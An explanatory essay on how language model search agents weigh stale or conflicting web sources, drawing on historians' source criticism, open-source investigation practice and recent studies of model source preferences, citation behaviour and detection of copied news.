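# Can language model agents practice source criticism when web evidence is stale or conflicting?

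## Source criticism and how a search agent reads the web

Source criticism is the practice of evaluating a source's origin, date, dependence on other sources and credibility before relying on it. Historians worked out most of its rules in the nineteenth century, for chronicles, charters and letters. Journalists, intelligence services and war-crimes investigators later adapted them. The rules now matter for software too, because people increasingly rely on search agents to read the web for them. A search agent is a language model that issues web queries, reads the results, can open pages, and writes an answer with citations.

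Suppose a resident asks a search agent whether visitor parking permits in her city are free. The city's own page, unchanged for four years, says they are, but a local blog post from last month says they cost £3 a day. The agent would answer "free" if it preferred official pages and "£3 a day" if it preferred recent ones, and either rule could be wrong. The city sets the charge, but its staff may have forgotten to update the page. The blogger may have bought a permit shortly before writing the post, or may have misread a proposal that the council later dropped. To choose between the pages, the agent needs to know who wrote each one, when, and on what information.

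### The historian's method

Historians learned to ask those questions of documents. Leopold von Ranke, the German historian associated with the method, published his first book in 1824 with a separate volume examining his sources. He made the textual criticism of the classical philologists a standard part of historical work. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1904), a manual first published in French in 1898, set out the steps for new students at the Sorbonne.

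They start from the fact that a historian cannot observe the past, much like a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from the laboratory boy's reports. The historian has a document that exists because somebody saw something, formed a belief about it and wrote it down, and others copied the writing. Criticism means tracing the document back through each of those steps to the observation. A search agent is in much the same position, since it knows the city's parking charges only through web pages.

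In external criticism, the critic tries to establish whether a document is still as its author left it, where it comes from, who wrote it, and when. Langlois and Seignobos call a document "good for nothing" if its author, place and date are all unknown. A name on the cover is only presumptive evidence, since forgers supply names too, so the critic checks it against the handwriting, the vocabulary, the official formulas and the events that the author mentions. Those events also help to date an undated text, including a web page. Its author wrote after the latest event he knew about, and probably before the next one he would have mentioned had he known of it.

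The critic then asks where the author got his information. If a book from 1890 copies passages from an 1850 work without acknowledgement, the earlier author is responsible for those passages. Three chroniclers who copied the same account count as one witness. All this work removes misleading documents but doesn't establish how much the remaining ones are worth.

In internal criticism, the historian takes up that second task and asks what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he was justified in believing it. Langlois and Seignobos list the usual reasons to doubt an author's good faith: he stands to gain, he has to make a report fit a rule, he favours or dislikes some group, he is vain, he wants to please his public, or he is improving a story. To judge his accuracy, they ask whether he was badly placed to see, wrote years afterwards, filled in a form without caring, or reported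 something that no one person could observe, such as the number of dead in a battle. If he got the fact from someone else, the same questions apply to that informant, and so on back to the first observer.

Source critics trust official documents less than readers usually do. The rules for writing a report can tempt its author to record that everything went as usual, so an authentic report can still be wrong in its details. A confident tone and plentiful detail are not evidence of accuracy. Some statements are safer than others, such as those that go against the author's interest or that the author makes in passing with no reason to distort them. For example, a council clerk who mentions the parking charge while announcing new office hours has no motive to overstate it, unlike a blogger who campaigns for free parking.

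The critic also has to judge each statement separately, because what we know about an author gives only general grounds for confidence. Even a good score for a whole website is therefore not enough. The city's page may be right about where to apply and wrong about the price. A single statement, even a good one, shows only that something is probable. To establish a fact, the historian shows that several statements are independent and then compares them.

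### What investigators added for online material

Unlike a charter in an archive, which stays more or less as it is, a web page can change or vanish an hour after somebody reads it. Investigators who work from publicly available online material (open-source intelligence, or OSINT) therefore added steps of their own. A standard for legal work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center.

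The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases, which investigators repeat as new leads turn up:

1. Online inquiry. They search and monitor, and keep a note of their question, their assumptions, their search terms and the search engines that led to the material.
2. Preliminary assessment. Is the item relevant, does it look reliable, is it likely to disappear, and is it safe to download?
3. Collection. They take a copy. For use in court the minimum is the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page with date and time. Good practice adds embedded files, metadata (data about a file, such as its upload time) and a hash value, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that the copy is unaltered.
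4. Preservation. They keep an untouched original apart from the working copies, and maintain a chain of custody, which is a chronological record of who held the item, when, and what they did with it.
5. Verification. They examine the source, the file and the content, and compare the three for consistency.
6. Investigative analysis. They interpret the material, draw conclusions and look for gaps.

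Langlois and Seignobos would recognize much of the verification phase. Investigators ask who funds a source, whether a person's other posts fit the place he claims to be in, and how long after the event he wrote. The Protocol is stricter about origins than everyday usage is. Investigators should call a copy the first they found online, never the first online, because an earlier one may have disappeared or circulated in private messages.

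Intelligence analysts can record such judgments with the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO still uses. It grades the source and the information separately. The *Admiralty Scale*, a version for software, labels sources from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. It labels information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. F and 6 let an analyst record a lack of knowledge without giving a low rating. An analyst might grade the city's page B4 (usually reliable source, doubtful information) and the unknown blogger's report F3 (source nobody can judge, possibly true information). If the council's minutes then confirmed the price, the blogger's report would become F1, keeping the F because the blogger would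 still be unknown.

In practice, raters struggle to judge a source separately from its information. They tend to give matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source determines their opinion of the information. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a practitioner newsletter and so weaker evidence, describes a similar problem in open-source work, where most workflows leave the distinction implicit and analysts form one combined judgement without noticing. A website's reliability also changes as its owners, editors or interests change.

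### Lateral reading

None of this shows a reader how to judge an unfamiliar website in a minute or two. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people try. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact checkers and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. They thought aloud while working on live websites, and could click anywhere or leave. The journal version is *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019).

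In one task, participants compared articles on school bullying from two organisations with similar names. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members, and the other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants evaluated minimumwage.com, whose nominal sponsor, the Employment Policies Institute, was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In a third, they had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California. The table gives the average results. The times for leaving the splinter group's page cover only participants who left it.

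| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the splinter group's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judgement of the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the splinter group's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Judgement of minimumwage.com (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find its nominal sponsor | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Answer on who paid for the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
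| Time to find the payer's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The fact checkers glanced at a page, then opened new tabs to search for the organisation behind it before returning to the article. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. One checker left the splinter group's page after eight seconds. Most historians and students read down the page, looking for signs of quality. Seven of the ten historians took the references at the foot of the splinter group's article as a mark of legitimacy. Students praised the layout and the absence of advertisements, and 60 per cent judged the splinter group the more reliable of the two.

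The checkers were the slowest on the lawsuit because they read through the search results before clicking on anything (Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint) and took the most time to verify the name. One historian, as his training would suggest, spent nearly three minutes in the original court filing, which does not contain the payer's name.

The groups were small, the setting was artificial, the researchers picked the sites, and two of the ten historians read much as the checkers did. Still, the gaps on the first two tasks are wide, even though historians criticise sources for a living. Most of the historians knew that they should ask who wrote a document and why, but they did not ask when the medium was unfamiliar. Language models may have a similar weakness. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents use information about the origin of claims, cites work from 2024 in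 which models weighted retrieved text by surface signs of relevance and not by credibility. Those models are long superseded, so the finding is only a reason to test newer ones.

To read laterally, an agent has to search for information about the blogger. Opening five pages about parking permits is not enough, because all the agent's queries are still about parking. Software can do this kind of search. *Attacks by Content* (2025), which treats source criticism as a task for AI agents, describes older classifiers that scored the bias and factuality of sources from their surface form. It contrasts these with a method Schlichtkrull published in 2024, which gathers outside evidence about a source's credibility and gives it to the model in a second round of retrieval.

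### From query to cited answer

The simplest way to let a language model use documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. With a search agent, the model directs the fetching. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on small artificial internets, uses a typical arrangement with two tools. One takes a query and returns up to ten results, each with a title, a short excerpt, a domain and an identifier. The other takes an identifier and returns the full text of the article. The agent can use these tools for up to 100 rounds before it gives an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation with the articles it used. This process can lose information about a source at every stage.

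The agent first writes a query, which excludes whatever it fails to match. If the agent turns the resident's question into "free visitor parking permit", the search engine may rank pages with the word "free" higher, and the council's minutes about a new charge may never appear. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center warn investigators that different terms and engines give different results, so they want investigators to record the ones that led to the evidence.

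The agent then gets a list of results. In *The Synthetic Web*, each result carries a domain but no field for author or date. When deciding what to open from such a list, the agent could see that a page belongs to the city but could easily miss that it is four years old. Other search tools return more. In *SourceBench* (2026), a language model grades the pages behind AI answers. To date a page, it looks first at a "last updated" field, then at the result's own date, and only then at clues in the text. This order is convenient but can mislead the grader, because a site that rebuilds its pages every night may put a new date on an old price. The grader also checks for a named author with verifiable credentials and an identifiable site owner, but a results list rarely has room for either.

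An agent that answers from the excerpts alone has only a sentence or two, without the surrounding text. An excerpt that reads "Visitor permits are free" may leave out the words that follow on the page, such as "until 31 March".

Opening the page restores the surrounding context, though perhaps not all of it. Investigators collect a page's source code and embedded metadata because the source code holds much more than a reader sees. A tool that returns only text passes on less than a reader sees. It drops logos and layout, which may be no loss, since they misled the Stanford students. But it can also drop a banner with the words "archived page" and the addresses behind the links, which are the easiest way to find out where the blogger got his price.

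The text now enters the model's input, next to the question and the other retrieved pages. The model may lose track of which sentence came from which page, and in a long session the software may shorten or summarise earlier pages, including their names and dates. Nothing in the input marks two pages as copies of one announcement. Checks at this stage tend to look at one passage at a time. For example, *LaunderBench* points out that Self-RAG, a method in which the model grades retrieved passages as it writes, grades how well each passage supports the answer but not whether the passages are independent of one another.

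Last, the model writes its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise what chatbots tell them, observes that the same assistant may produce a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, which makes it hard to tell the source from the summary. If the agent writes "Visitor permits cost £3 a day" and links to the blog, the resident can't tell from the answer that the city's page has a different price. She can follow the link to check the claim, but she won't know who the blogger is or why the agent preferred him unless the agent explains. The post may also have changed by the time she clicks, and without a saved copy she can't see what the agent read.

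### Three senses of "practising" source criticism

People who ask whether agents can practise source criticism may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say a language model can practice source criticism may mean only that it can state the rules. Asked how to judge a web page, it will list the author, the date, the motive and the need for a second source. This is easy, since the rules have been in print for more than a century. Langlois and Seignobos remark that everyone accepts the usefulness of criticism in theory, but they compare practicing it to learning to swim, where beginners have to suppress the movements that come naturally. The rules can be quite exact. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a prompt for a judging model that defines independence by evidence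 root, meaning the original document or observation from which a page's support for a claim comes. The judge groups the cited sources by root, however many websites they come from, and passes the answer only if there are at least two roots. A model that can recite all this could still count five copies of one source as five independent sources when it answers a question itself.

A stricter test is whether the model applies the rules once it is told how the sources relate. The tester states that the blog post copies a newspaper report, or that the city replaced its page in March, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, provides less information. The model is warned to evaluate its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones, but it has to decide which those are. In one task, the only source that answers the question is untrustworthy,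 and the model should decline to answer. In another, two sources of very different quality contradict each other slightly. In a third, the model has to write a factual summary without letting unreliable pages influence it.

The resident's parking question is harder still, because she doesn't know, and so can't tell the agent, that one page is old or that the blogger may be repeating a rumour. The agent has to recognise unprompted that it needs to check for such things, and then work them out. *The Synthetic Web* comes close to testing this, though it gives the agent more guidance than the resident did. Its prompt includes advice to be sceptical and compare sources, but deliberately leaves out detailed instructions in source criticism, to measure what agents do by default.

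An agent can fail her for two different reasons. The search tool may not have passed on the date of the city's page, in which case no instruction to check dates will help and somebody has to change the tool. Or the date may have been in the input but the model did not use it, which better instructions or training might correct. An experiment that gives the model its documents directly, with authors and dates attached, can isolate the second fault. On the live web, either fault could be the cause, and only a log of what the tools returned can show which one it was.

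## How to weigh primary, derivative and authoritative sources

Even when a search returns both the city's page and the blog post, each with an author and a date, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each one. The usual advice is to prefer primary sources. For a given question, a primary source is the document or witness closest to the fact. A derivative source takes its claim from another source and adds no new observation.

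Both terms describe a relation between a source and a question. A company's press release about a new battery is primary for what the company said. It is weak evidence that the battery works, because the people who wrote it want to sell batteries and may never have tested one. Most sources are like this:

| Source | Primary for | Not primary for |
|---|---|---|
| Company's press release | What the company announced | Whether the product works |
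| Minutes of a council meeting | What the council decided about parking | Whether wardens enforce the decision |
| Blog post by a permit holder | What the blogger paid | What the council decided |
| Report of a drug trial | What happened to the patients in that trial | The earlier trials it summarises |

Being primary is different from being authoritative, official or popular, though people often use the word as if it meant one of these. A source is authoritative on a question if it has the standing or the competence to settle it, as a court does on the meaning of a law. It is official if an institution publishes it in its own name, and popular if many people visit it, follow it or link to it. A passer-by who films a fire is a primary source but has none of the other three qualities. The parking department's social media account is official but can't overrule the council. An encyclopedia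 article with a million readers is popular and may well be accurate, but it is still derivative.

### The argument for the original

The argument for preferring the primary source has three premises: retelling can lose or alter content, it adds no new observation to make up for the loss, and the original author was well placed to know the truth and willing to report it. If all three hold, no retelling can be better evidence than the original, but each premise has hard cases.

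Take an official page with an error. The council votes for £3 a day, and a clerk types £30 into the city's page. A reporter who sat through the meeting prints £3 in the local newspaper. The danger of retelling is real here, but it affects the official page, because the clerk was retelling the vote. An agent that treats "official" as another word for "primary" will give the resident the wrong price. An agent that asks where the clerk got the figure will look for the minutes and find £3. (The page is still primary for what the city tells its residents, which would matter to someone contesting a fine.)

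A later source may also add something to the original. Suppose a trial reports that a drug halves the relapse rate, and a review later recomputes the figure from the trial's data, finds that the researchers counted some patients twice, and arrives at a much smaller effect. Although the review contains no new observations, it corrects a mistake that an agent insisting on the original would repeat. The trial report is still the right source for what the researchers claimed, but the review is better evidence on whether the drug works. If the reviewers had only repeated the trial's conclusion, the review would be derivative on that point, so the agent has to read how the reviewers reached their figure.

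The premise about the author fails most often when the author has something to gain. A battery maker knows its battery best but also has the most reason to exaggerate. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, note that providers of primary information may show only its good side. They recommend that answers about products also draw on other people's reviews, which they class as secondary. But a reviewer who runs the battery flat ten times and times it is a primary source for how long it lasted, so the agent needs another firsthand account, from someone with no stake in the result.

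An agent has good reason to find and read the original source, because it can't otherwise see what a retelling left out. Whether it should believe the original is a separate question that depends on the author's motives and on whether anyone has checked the claim since.

### Which kinds of source models favour

Real websites are poor material for testing how a model weighs sources, because the model may already know the answer and its training data are full of opinions about the BBC and Reddit. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided both problems by inventing the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts. They then attributed the conflicting versions to four types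 of source: government agencies such as the civil registry of an invented town, newspapers with names like "The Herald", social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private persons with common American names.

The 13 models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families and ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two small tables that disagreed on one value and had to answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues did not count the answers. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter, rescaled the two so that they summed to one, and calculated

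preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

If a model gives A a probability of 55 per cent when the tables have no sources, and 70 per cent when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry on that pair is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference the model has for A itself. The researchers averaged the result over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score zero.

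Every model favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available", even when the source was only a username. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above both persons and social media users. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government source gained about 30 points against an unattributed fact but only about 3 against a social media user. That model responded far more to whether a source was named than to what type of source it was, although a random username gives a reader almost no information about where the fact came from.

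All the models also tended to favor the newspaper with the larger circulation and the user with more followers. Academic titles, age, gender and a newspaper's closeness to the place in question had only weak effects.

The order is sensible as a first guess. A civil registry should be more reliable than a stranger on a date of birth, and the models had no other information to judge by. The experiment can't show whether they would abandon this order when they should, because none of its sources had a motive to lie or a better view of the event. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans rated an individual above a newspaper, finding the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet paper *Pravda*. The models also had no chance to reason before answering. When the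 researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, and 11 of the 13 produced the same order as before. Repeating the less credible source's table was enough to reverse the preference, which bears on how to count independent sources.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them facts to choose between. They tested 15 contrasts in 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the experiment but significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when choosing between facts and the other when asked. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, for example, favored younger people over older ones in the experiment but older people when asked. An agent's stated preference would have been misleading in about a fifth of these cases,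 so anyone who wants to know how it weighs sources has to observe its choices.

Models do adjust their choice of source to the topic. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, items with the same content attributed to different real publishers, journals and shops. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers on health and 19 per cent of the time for papers on computer vision. This is a step towards judging a source by the question, though it takes into account only the journal's field and not the basis for a paper's claims. The models responded less sensibly to credentials. Some favoured news sources with more followers and others those with fewer, whereas Schuster and colleagues found a uniform preference for popular sources. Stating the year a source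 was established also had a different effect from stating its equivalent age in years.

Newer agents working with live search results are still swayed by a website's name. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and worked out which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then swapped the website names and left the rest of the text unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna picked the same product 27 percentage points more often under a favoured name than under a disfavoured one, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 38.5 points more often. For papers, the differences were about 14 points in both models. The name could also outweigh the content. In pairs where one item met one requirement fewer and the agent chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time, at the median,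 if that item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site. With the sites the other way round, it chose the worse item 2 per cent of the time.

These agents were choosing things to buy, book or read, and may behave differently when they choose between facts. When a listing had no price, agents sometimes justified choosing the favoured shop by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding an identical price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, but by very different amounts. Tulu-3-8B went from choosing the favoured shop 87.6 per cent of the time to 59.3 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B only from 96.4 to 93.6 per cent. A careful reader would also use a shop's reputation while the price was missing, but would stop once the price was given, which Qwen3.5-27B mostly failed to do.

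Training can make a model favour a source out of habit. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. A preference for government pages could arise in the same way if such pages were usually right in the training data. The preference would then apply even to a government page that contains a clerk's typing error.

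### What deployed systems cite

Studies of deployed systems measure which pages end up in the citations, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a good source. The grading model in *SourceBench* scores each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, among them accuracy, neutrality and the reputation of the domain. The pages come from 12 systems: eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google Search. Together the systems returned 3,996 sources for 100 questions. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, graded whole websites instead. They gave four assistants 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and looked up each cited site in the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover about 8,000 domains. Three products appear in both studies,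 and their order is exactly reversed:

| | Page quality score (out of 100) | Share of rated citations from credible sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.2% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Pro in the first column) | 78.5 | 86.3% |

Part of the explanation is that the questions differ, and the product versions may differ too. The number of citations probably also matters. In the tests by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, so GPT-5 had more chances to include middling ones. Outright bad sources were rare for all the assistants, ranging from 0.7 per cent of rated citations for Perplexity to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4o. They were more common on the war in Ukraine, where GPT-4o reached 4.6 per cent. Qwen Chat, the fourth assistant, cited credible sites 80 per cent of the time overall but only 66 per cent on local claims,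 the kind our resident asks about.

GPT-5 used a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8 per cent of its rated citations were credible, compared with 69.8 per cent in the rest. Longer reasoning may have helped it choose better sources, but GPT-5 switched modes itself, so the 58 conversations may have been on topics where credible sources were easier to find.

The page grades in *SourceBench* have weaknesses. GPT-5 came first on six of the eight qualities, but the other eleven systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4 points. In a check on 45 pages, the grading model differed from human graders by about half a point on most qualities. One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, the search tool that ranked third.

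The *SourceBench* rubric treats government, education and science sites as primary sources, whatever the question. Vykopal and colleagues automatically counted government sites as credible, so a defence ministry's page about its own army's losses could count as credible too. Neither method measures how close a source is to the fact it reports. Over a third of Perplexity's citations went to fact-checking sites, which may be careful and correct but often report evidence gathered by others.

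Mochizuki and colleagues treated "primary" as a relation between a source and a question. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 about the policies and ideology of political parties, and counted a citation as primary only if it went to the website of the party the question was about. The Democratic Party's site, for example, counted as primary for a question about the Democrats but as an opponent's site for one about the Republicans. For Japanese parties, 61 to 63 per cent of each model's citations went to the party's own website. For American parties, the share was 43.9 per cent for GPT-5, 28.1 per cent for Claude and 27.0 per cent for Gemini.

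The American figures probably understate how often the models reached original material. Many citations went to the American Presidency Project, a university archive that reproduces speeches and official papers with little editing. A word-for-word copy of a candidate's speech is nearly as good as the original for establishing what the candidate said, but a count by web domain classifies it as secondary. A higher share of primary sources would not always be better, because a party's site, though the right place to find its promises, is a poor source on whether it kept its previous ones.

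### Popularity and presentation

Popularity might explain which pages get cited, if closeness to the fact doesn't. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The pages the assistants cited came from more popular domains, as ranked by the Tranco list, than the full set of pages their searches returned. The few cited pages that no search had returned, which the model had presumably recalled from training, came from domains that ranked higher still.

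Amani and colleagues describe the cited domains as "more authoritative" when they present this result and as more popular when they summarise it. Their data support only the second description. A popularity rank belongs to a whole domain, so every YouTube video and Reddit comment shares its host's rank, whoever wrote it. Those two sites dominated the search results of ChatGPT and Grok in the same study. The rank also reflects how many people use a site, for whatever reason. For example, few people outside a city visit its council's website, even though the council's minutes are there. An agent that treated popularity as authority would go wrong most often on local and specialised questions, where the best-informed source has a small audience.

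The agents may not respond to popularity as such, since popular sites differ from others in many ways. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each and compared the pages it cited with those it didn't. With ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, a cited page had turned up in more of the other runs than an uncited page about 65 per cent of the time, and had the longer excerpt about 62 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent for each. The pattern was slightly weaker with ChatGPT 5.3 Instant. Neither difference concerns who wrote the page or how the writer got the information.

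All these comparisons are observational, and pages that differ in popularity or length usually differ in content too. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, ran a controlled test of presentation. They had GPT-5.4 search the web for 130 everyday questions and saved everything it received. From the results they picked 113 pairs of pages that supported the same required fact, so the model could properly cite either page. A second model, Grok 4.3, wrote two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists or a table. Both versions had the same facts and were nearly the same length. Selvam and Ghosh then put each version back into the saved session, changed nothing else, and had GPT-5.4 write its answer again.

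The structured version received half a citation more per answer than the prose version, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.84. Pages in prose averaged 2.7 citations, so the gain is noticeable for the same information. The answers contained no more citations in total, and the other page in the pair lost none, so the gain probably came at the expense of the remaining sources. It is unclear whether structure makes a page more likely to be cited at all, because the estimated increase was 4.5 percentage points with an interval that includes zero. The rewrites also differed in some of their wording, and when the researchers only rearranged the prose into a list, the effect was unstable. If the result carries over to other questions, council minutes written in long paragraphs would get fewer citations than a blog post that gives the same price under headings.

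In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1 per cent of the pages that first appeared at the top of a results list and 42.8 per cent of those in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 points. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages of a pair and changed nothing else, the higher place raised the citation rate by 7.9 points, and in a further set of 56 pairs it made no difference. Most of the original gap may therefore have come from search engines placing more relevant pages first. Single answers are also a noisy guide. When the researchers regenerated a sample of answers from identical input, GPT-5.4 changed whether it cited the page 15 per cent of the time.

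## When several pages are really one source

Even when most of the pages an agent finds agree, they may all rely on one source. Suppose the resident's agent finds the city's old page, which lists visitor permits as free, and five pages that give the price as £3 a day: the blog post, two local newspapers, a residents' forum and a property website. Both newspapers may have printed the same news agency story, the blogger may have read it in one of them, and the forum and the property website may have taken the price from the blog. The five pages would then contain a single piece of evidence, the agency reporter's account, and she may have misread the council's agenda.

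### What makes sources independent

Two sources are independent on a claim if their support for it traces to different evidence roots. In this example all five pages trace to one root, the agenda that the reporter read. If the blogger had also paid £3 at a ticket machine, his payment would be a second root, and the blog would be independent of the newspapers.

Readers can see a page's wording, outlet and owner far more easily than the original source of its information, but none of these establishes whether two pages are independent. A journalist can reword an entire agency story without doing any new reporting, and dozens of newspapers subscribe to the same agency. Rival companies print the same press release, while two papers with one owner may each send a reporter to the council meeting and so provide two observations of the vote, though the owner may want both to slant it. Independence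 also has to be judged claim by claim, since two papers may share the agency's paragraph on the price and each interview a different resident about it.

The same goes for teams of agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three separate messages. An agent therefore gets little confirmation from asking two copies of itself to read the same five pages.

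In the eighth chapter of their second book, Langlois and Seignobos say that when historians compare statements, a hundred authors who reproduce one observation still amount to one observation. Counting them separately would be like counting the printed copies of a book as different documents. They add that the historian may not treat agreement between statements as conclusive until he has shown that the statements are independent, though people's first impulse is to count every document and treat doubtful cases as independent.

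Historians look for shared mistakes to find out who copied whom, as an examiner does with similar papers from neighbouring candidates. Two people who watch a complicated event won't report the same details in the same order, so accounts that match throughout probably have a common origin. Langlois and Seignobos therefore argue that agreement proves more when it covers only a few points, a rule they call a paradox. Suppose a newspaper describes a council debate, a blogger describes a faulty ticket machine, and both mention £3. Their agreement is better evidence for that figure than two identical paragraphs would be.

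### How much a copy adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the agent starts with a 10 per cent probability that permits cost £3, or odds of 1 to 9. A local website would report that price with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the ratio is 4. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent. But if the second and third websites automatically republish the first, their reports will follow the first whether the price is right or wrong.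 Each of these additional reports then has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 31 per cent.

Usually the agent can't tell whether the second report is a copy. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is, and that a copyist never checks anything. If the claim is true, the second report appears with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, it appears with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio falls from 4 to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The same calculation for other chances of copying gives:

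| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 31% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of copying lowers the ratio by more than a quarter, because it raises the chance of a second report from 0.2 to 0.28 when the claim is false, but only from 0.8 to 0.82 when it is true.

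The calculation gives some weight to a doubtful second report, which Langlois and Seignobos would not count at all. It also treats a reprint as evidence when the editor's decision to print depends on whether the claim is true. For example, an editor might call the council before running the agency's story, and drop the story if the council denies the price.

### How much of the news is copied

Copying is common in news. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) randomly sampled 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their program linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the collection and so left out the near-copies of many articles.

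The program cuts the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, known as shingles. It then estimates the Jaccard similarity of two articles, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing all 20 billion pairs in full would take too long. The program therefore applies 64 scrambling functions to each article's shingles and keeps the smallest result from each, a technique called MinHash. It estimates J as the proportion of these 64 numbers on which two articles match. An index finds pairs whose numbers partly match, and the program links those from different outlets if J is at least about 0.6. Articles linked directly or indirectly form a chain. Most of the 12,243 chains spanned only two outlets, but 165 spanned more than ten.

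Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs both articles carried the same agency story, in 40 the outlets had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material, such as a column. Eight pairs reproduced a press release and one came from a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The remaining 27 were false matches on standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting lines that recur in many articles removed nearly all the false matches and left the overall share at 18.9 per cent. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and always agreed with each other on whether one article depended on the other.

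The program detects most reprints but misses rewritten articles. The researchers edited 200 articles the way a newspaper trims agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30 per cent. The program linked 92 per cent of these to their originals. When three language models reworded the same articles, keeping every fact, name and number, the program linked none of them.

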